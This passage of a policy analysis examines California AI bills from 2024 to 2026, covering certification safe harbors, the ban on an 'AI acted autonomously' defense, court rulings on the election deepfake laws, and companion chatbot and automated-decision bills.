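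His bill offered a **safe harbor**, which shields a party from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. The Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be an affirmative defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage, so a defendant who proved it would defeat any claim except one of intentional misconduct.

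McNerney argued that independent experts could update standards faster than the state. A group of academics and civil society experts agreed, writing that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies. The legal protection was meant to give companies a reason to submit to outside checks.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) calls independent evaluation "a strong policy aim" but objects to rewarding it with protection from negligence claims. In its example, a company puts certified self-driving software in its fleet despite noticing serious safety problems, and a car kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer, even if both had been negligent. Companies would also have a reason not to look for problems, since knowing about them might make their conduct appear intentional.

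Counsel also worried that the certifiers, who would compete for developers' business, might lower their standards to attract it. The certifiers would audit their own independence from the industry, and the Attorney General could not modify their plans. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, said it was one of only a handful of organizations qualified for the role.

The argument about incentives is convincing for the bill as McNerney first wrote it, but it does not rule out every safe harbor. A strict certifier could demand more care than a court would, and the products it certified might then be safer even with the legal protection. SB 813 required "heightened care" but did little to make sure certifiers enforced it.

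Consumer advocates and industry groups both opposed the bill. CalChamber complained of unclear terms and said the Attorney General's office lacked the necessary technical expertise. TechNet preferred established standards bodies and feared that the new organizations would leave out industry's views. The Consumer Attorneys of California objected to the immunity. They said a company could already tell a court it had followed good safety standards, and that the court should decide whether this was enough.

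McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a **rebuttable presumption** of due care. A court would assume that the developer of a certified product had been careful, but the injured person could overcome this with contrary evidence. The pedestrian's family could, for example, produce test results that the developer had ignored. The fleet company would get no protection, because the presumption covered only developers. Since people who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness, the amended bill offered developers much less than the original. McNerney also agreed to have the Attorney General write conflict-of-interest rules for certifiers.

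With those changes, the committee passed the bill 10–0 on April 29, 2025. Niello, Wahab and Akilah Weber Pierson did not vote, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Appropriations Committee's staff then warned of potentially significant costs to the state Department of Justice, and the committee held the bill on May 23.

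McNerney revived it in January 2026 without the presumption. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that, after more changes in the Assembly, it passed both houses on August 30 and Newsom signed it on September 9. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reports that the enacted law requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating independent organizations that assess AI risks. Developers do not have to use these organizations. If someone sues, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which is close to what the Consumer Attorneys had said the law should be.

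### AB 316: blaming the machine

Unlike SB 813, which would have given defendants a new defense, AB 316 removed one. Assemblymember Maggy Krell, a Sacramento Democrat, wanted to stop anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports no known case of a defendant succeeding with this argument. It describes a similar attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. The bill was therefore mostly preventive. Its sponsors, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization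 for Social Media Safety, wanted to settle the point before companies spent years testing it in court.

TechNet and CalChamber accepted the bill's aim but feared that judges might read it as barring any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence of what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, or who else was at fault. Counsel answered that the bill excluded only the defense that the AI caused the harm on its own, and that plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their case.

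The committee passed the bill 12–0 on June 24, 2025. In September the Senate added language addressing the opponents' concerns. The enacted law lets defendants raise any other defense and present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, according to AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025). The Senate passed the bill 38–0 and the Assembly approved the changes 78–0, as LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) shows. Newsom signed it on October 13. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

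Suppose an AI-powered warehouse robot injures a visitor. The warehouse owner cannot argue that nobody is responsible because the robot made its own decision. The owner can still argue that a falling shelf caused the injury, that the visitor ignored a barrier, or that the robot's manufacturer is partly to blame.

The owner can also argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the robot did. This comes close to the argument that AB 316 forbids, because autonomy often makes a system's behavior hard to predict. The staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), had noted that courts may struggle to apply foreseeability to such systems, and the bill leaves that problem to them.

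## Limits on speech and rights to sue: deepfake, chatbot and automated-decision bills

AB 316 limited what defendants can argue once they are sued. Other AI bills raised the prior questions of whether California could restrict the content at all and who could sue over it. On July 2, 2024, the committee took up two bills on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of candidates and officials. AB 2655, by Assemblymember Marc Berman, put duties on large online platforms. AB 2839, by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, let people sue those who distributed the fakes. Newsom signed both that September, and within a year a federal judge had ruled against both.

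### Two federal limits

The First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. A law that restricts speech because of its subject or message faces **strict scrutiny**, which means the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way.

False speech has some protection too. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that public officials can win damages for defamation about their official conduct only if they prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against lying about military honors, so even a deliberate lie can have constitutional protection.

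Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online platform as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts, and it overrides state laws that conflict with it. A newspaper that prints a defamatory letter can be liable for it, but a website that hosts the same letter usually can't. The letter's writer can be liable in both cases. Section 230 was therefore an obstacle for AB 2655, but not for AB 2839 as applied to the people who made and posted deepfakes.

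### AB 2655: duties on platforms

AB 2655 covered platforms with at least a million California users. In the 120 days before an election, they would have to block deepfakes that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to undermine confidence in the result. At other times, platforms would have to label these deepfakes. Users could report a deepfake, and the platform would have 36 hours to respond. Candidates, officials and public prosecutors could then ask a court to order compliance.

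The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *AB 2655 (Berman)* (2024), identified problems under both federal limits. Counsel wrote that the bill could make a platform liable for failing to block users' content, while courts had applied Section 230 to "virtually all suits arising from third-party content". Supporters answered that plaintiffs could win only a court order, not damages. Counsel noted that the bill also awarded attorney's fees, which might count as liability, and Berman agreed to remove them. Counsel wrote that it was "far from settled law" whether Section 230 also blocks suits that seek only a court order.

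Counsel objected on First Amendment grounds that a platform would be liable if it "should have known" that content was deceptive. This standard is close to negligence and easier to prove than actual malice. The bill also presumed in many cases that the deepfake's creator had acted with malice, so a platform might have to prove what a creator it didn't know had been thinking. Berman agreed to make platforms liable only if they knew that the content met the bill's definition or recklessly disregarded that fact.

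He accepted three other changes:

- Platforms would no longer have to host candidates' labeled deepfakes of themselves.
- They would no longer have to keep blocked content for five years and give it to state agencies and researchers on request.
- The bill would no longer cover the "sending" of content, which might have required platforms to scan private messages.

Even so, counsel predicted a First Amendment challenge and called the bill "arguably" vulnerable to it. The American Civil Liberties Union's California affiliate, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Oakland Privacy opposed the bill, as did the technology industry. Oakland Privacy doubted that any platform could know everything every candidate in the state had said and done.

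The Assembly approved the final version 59–8, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. X Corp., which owns the social network X, and the video platform Rumble challenged the law in federal court. Judge John Mendez ruled for them in August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) holds that Section 230 overrides the law, even though the law allowed only court orders, not damages. Berman's amendments therefore did not solve the main problem. Mendez did not decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment.

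The injunction protects only X Corp. and Rumble. However, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025) records that the state agreed not to enforce the law against any other platform either, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. That agreement ends if an appeals court throws out the judgment.

In January 2026, California asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to revive AB 2655, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The state argued that the law does not treat platforms as publishers, because it leaves them no choice about what to remove. X Corp. replied in its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) that Section 230 forbids taking this choice away from platforms. X Corp.'s argument is stronger, because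 the state's reasoning would let any legislature get around Section 230 by making removal compulsory.

X Corp. also described the practical burden. Its users publish about 170 billion posts a year, or roughly 466 million a day, and the law would cover at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections. A platform could be sued for removing too little but not for removing too much, so the safest policy would be to take down anything doubtful.

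In its brief, X Corp. quotes the committee's analysis as evidence that legislators knew about the Section 230 problem, and says that Mendez cited it too. Counsel's candor thus helped the law's challengers. But the analysis described the bill before Berman's amendments and said they would help protect it, which X Corp. omits from its summary.

In California's lawsuit against Meta, the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial court denies it Section 230 protection. A platform that loses this argument early may therefore have to go through the rest of the case before it can appeal. Cope (2026) criticizes the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, an article for the EFF.

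### AB 2839: duties on people who distribute deepfakes

Counsel were more optimistic about AB 2839. The bill applied only to people who distributed a deceptive election message knowing it was false or with reckless disregard for the truth, which matched the *Sullivan* test. Plaintiffs would need clear and convincing evidence, and most of the restrictions applied only in the 120 days before an election. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024) concludes that the bill was "arguably narrowly tailored". The committee passed the bill 10–1, according to FastDemocracy.

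Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr. Reagan", sued on the day Newsom signed the bill. He had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a mock campaign advertisement, and Newsom had said that such videos should be illegal. Mendez temporarily blocked most of the law on October 2, 2024. In August 2025 he ruled for Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humor.

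The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) accepts that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. The law failed because of the means it used. Mendez gave several reasons:

- **Viewpoint:** The law punished a fake that hurt a candidate but not one that helped.
- **Harm:** It covered content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm. Defamation and fraud laws generally require more.
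- **Alternatives:** The state had not shown that fact-checking, public education or existing laws would fail. It could also have written a narrower law, for example one against false statements about when and where to vote.
- **Vagueness:** A fake video of a candidate promising open borders might please some voters and anger others, so nobody could reliably say whether it would harm the candidate. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered Kohls's Harris video.
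- **Satire:** The law exempted satire only if it carried a prominent disclaimer, which Mendez said "would kill the joke".

The staff analysis had listed satire as exempt without mentioning a disclaimer, so the disclaimer requirement may have been added after the hearing. Many of the other problems were already in the bill. Counsel had relied on cases in which the Supreme Court said that deliberate lies about officials have no protection, but Mendez relied on *Alvarez*, which neither staff analysis discusses, and treated intent to deceive as insufficient without actual harm.

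Mendez considered the right to sue the most important difference between AB 2839 and older laws such as defamation. Anyone who received a deepfake could sue the person who distributed it, even if that person had only reposted it. He wrote that the law allowed "almost anyone to act as a censorship czar". Counsel had described this right but had not raised it as a constitutional problem. The EFF had come closer to Mendez's objection, warning that the bill would burden people who republished content they had not made.

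If someone reposts a fake video of a candidate for mayor, the candidate could sue for defamation. Any voter who saw the video, including the candidate's most committed supporters, could also sue under AB 2839, and the person who reposted it might have to pay the voter's legal fees. Even a weak claim could deter people from posting jokes.

The committee had already considered a fix, AB 502 by Pellerin and Berman, which would have narrowed the right to sue, clarified the disclaimer and widened the exception for satire, according to the committee. The EFF and the First Amendment Coalition still opposed it. The committee passed it 11–2 on July 15, 2025, with both Republicans voting no (California Senate, *AB 502*, 2025). Six weeks later, Mendez suggested that California could limit lawsuits to candidates whom false speech had actually harmed. Addressing his other objections, especially on viewpoint,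 would have required a larger rewrite.

The AB 2839 injunction protects only the three plaintiffs. Other people could still be sued under the law, though they could cite Mendez's reasoning in their defense.

### Companion chatbots: two ways to write a right to sue

Section 230 protects a platform from liability for information that someone else provides. That protection is much less certain for companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, because the operator supplies the system that writes the replies. It is also unsettled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, to treat such output as protected speech. Megan Garcia had brought the case after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot. She also campaigned for SB 243, Senator Steve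 Padilla's bill on companion chatbots.

The enacted version of SB 243 requires chatbot operators to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must, at least every three hours, remind the user that the chatbot is not human and suggest taking a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for that user.

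A person injured by a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The fixed sum matters because the harm from a missed warning is often hard to measure in dollars. If an operator failed to give a teenager 20 reminders and each failure counted as a violation, the claim would be worth $20,000 even without a medical bill. But the teenager would first have to show that the failures caused an injury. AB 2839 had no similar requirement for people who received a deepfake.

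AB 1064, by Bauer-Kahan, would have gone further by barring companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations. The Attorney General could have sought $25,000 per violation, and a child who suffered actual harm could have sued for damages, including punitive damages.

The bills differed most in what they required of companies. A company can comply with SB 243 by following set procedures and keep records to prove it. Under AB 1064, it would have had to judge in advance what its chatbot might do in any conversation with a child. That requirement would have given companies a stronger reason to make their products safe, but also a reason to exclude children altogether, because language models can produce almost anything.

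Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025. He said AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban on minors' use of these products. In April 2026, Judiciary approved another children's chatbot bill, SB 1119.

### Automated decisions: who enforces the rules

When software rejects a job or loan application, the applicant may never learn that software was involved. A right to sue is of little use to people who do not know they have grounds to sue, so the main bills on automated decisions began with a requirement to notify people.

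In 2024, Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 would have required companies to assess the effects of their decision tools and to notify people before using the tools for important decisions. It failed at the end of the session. Her 2025 bill, AB 1018, would have required developers to test their systems, and companies using those systems to notify people, let them correct wrong information and offer an appeal. The Attorney General and other public agencies would have enforced it. The bill stalled on the Senate floor in September 2025.

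SB 420, also by Padilla, took a similar approach to high-risk systems and relied on the Attorney General and the state's Civil Rights Department for enforcement. It did not become law in 2025. McNerney's SB 7, which he called the "No Robo Bosses Act", covered only employment. It would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems and barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone. The Labor Commissioner would have enforced it. SB 7 passed both houses, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying that its notice requirements were too unfocused and covered even harmless tools.

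There is a good case for public enforcement. An agency can demand data on thousands of decisions and find a pattern of discrimination that one rejected applicant could not see. It can also ignore trivial mistakes in a notice that private lawyers might turn into large class actions. But agencies have limited staff and may never reach an individual's case. People could still sue under existing discrimination law, but for a violation of the notice rules alone, they would usually depend on the agency.

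Giving enforcement to public agencies did not end opposition to these bills. Businesses also objected to the cost of testing, notices and appeals, which they would have had to pay even if nobody sued.

### The remaining bills

SB 942, Becker's bill on labeling AI-generated content, drew the most detailed technical objections of the remaining bills with a public transcript. At the April 16, 2024 hearing, according to CalMatters, TechNet's Dylan Hoffman said that nobody could yet reliably watermark AI-written text. He added that University of Maryland researchers had broken every available watermarking method and inserted false marks into images. Becker answered that his bill required disclosure and did not prescribe a technology. The tally was apparently 7–1 when Umberg left the roll open for absent members. The enacted law covers images, video and audio but not text, so Hoffman's clearest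 example no longer applied.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists SB 896 on its consent calendar for that day. The committee voted 12–0 to pass SB 11 on April 1, 2025, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 11* (2025). The performers' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, while technology and business groups opposed it, according to the California Assembly's *SB 11*.

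| Bill | Main rule | Legal question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2602 (2024) | Voids some contract terms that let a company replace a performer with a digital replica | Did the performer give informed consent? | Signed September 2024 |
| AB 1836 (2024) | Restricts digital replicas of dead performers | Can heirs sue without blocking protected speech? | Signed September 2024 |
| SB 11 (2025) | Requires tools that can copy a person's voice or face to warn users about unlawful use | Who is responsible, the toolmaker or the user? | Vetoed October 2025 |
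| SB 981 (2024) | Requires social media platforms to let people report sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves | What can a state require of platforms? | Signed September 2024 |
| AB 621 (2025) | Lets victims sue those who knowingly help others make or spread sexually explicit deepfakes | How far does liability reach beyond the creator? | Signed October 2025 |
| AB 2013 (2024) | Requires developers to publish summaries of their training data | Can the state compel this disclosure? | Signed September 2024; xAI sued |
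| SB 942 (2024) | Requires large AI providers to mark AI-made images, video and audio and offer a detection tool | Is compliance technically possible? | Signed September 2024; start delayed to August 2026 |
| AB 1008 (2024) | Applies the state's privacy law to personal information in AI systems | Can a model itself contain personal information? | Signed September 2024 |
| SB 896 (2024) | Requires state agencies to disclose some uses of generative AI | What must the government tell the public? | Signed September 2024 |
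| AB 412 (2025) | Helps copyright owners learn whether a developer trained on their work | Does federal copyright law leave room for a state rule? | Passed the Assembly; delayed until 2026 |

Most of the bills that became law require disclosure or protect an identifiable person whose face, voice or data someone has used. They avoid AB 2839's most serious weakness because they don't require the state to decide which political messages are harmful. Private lawsuits are also easier to justify when there is a clear victim, as in AB 1836 and AB 621. Where the harm is spread across the public, as with unlabeled AI images, SB 942 leaves enforcement to government lawyers. Disclosure laws can still be challenged, because the First Amendment also limits what a state can force people to say. A district court refused to block the training-data law for xAI, and California asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold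 that decision, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. The Legislature continued to work on consent in 2026 with Becker's SB 1142, which proposed to let people withdraw permission for digital replicas of themselves and report unauthorized ones to platforms, according to the California Senate's *SB 1142 (Becker)*.
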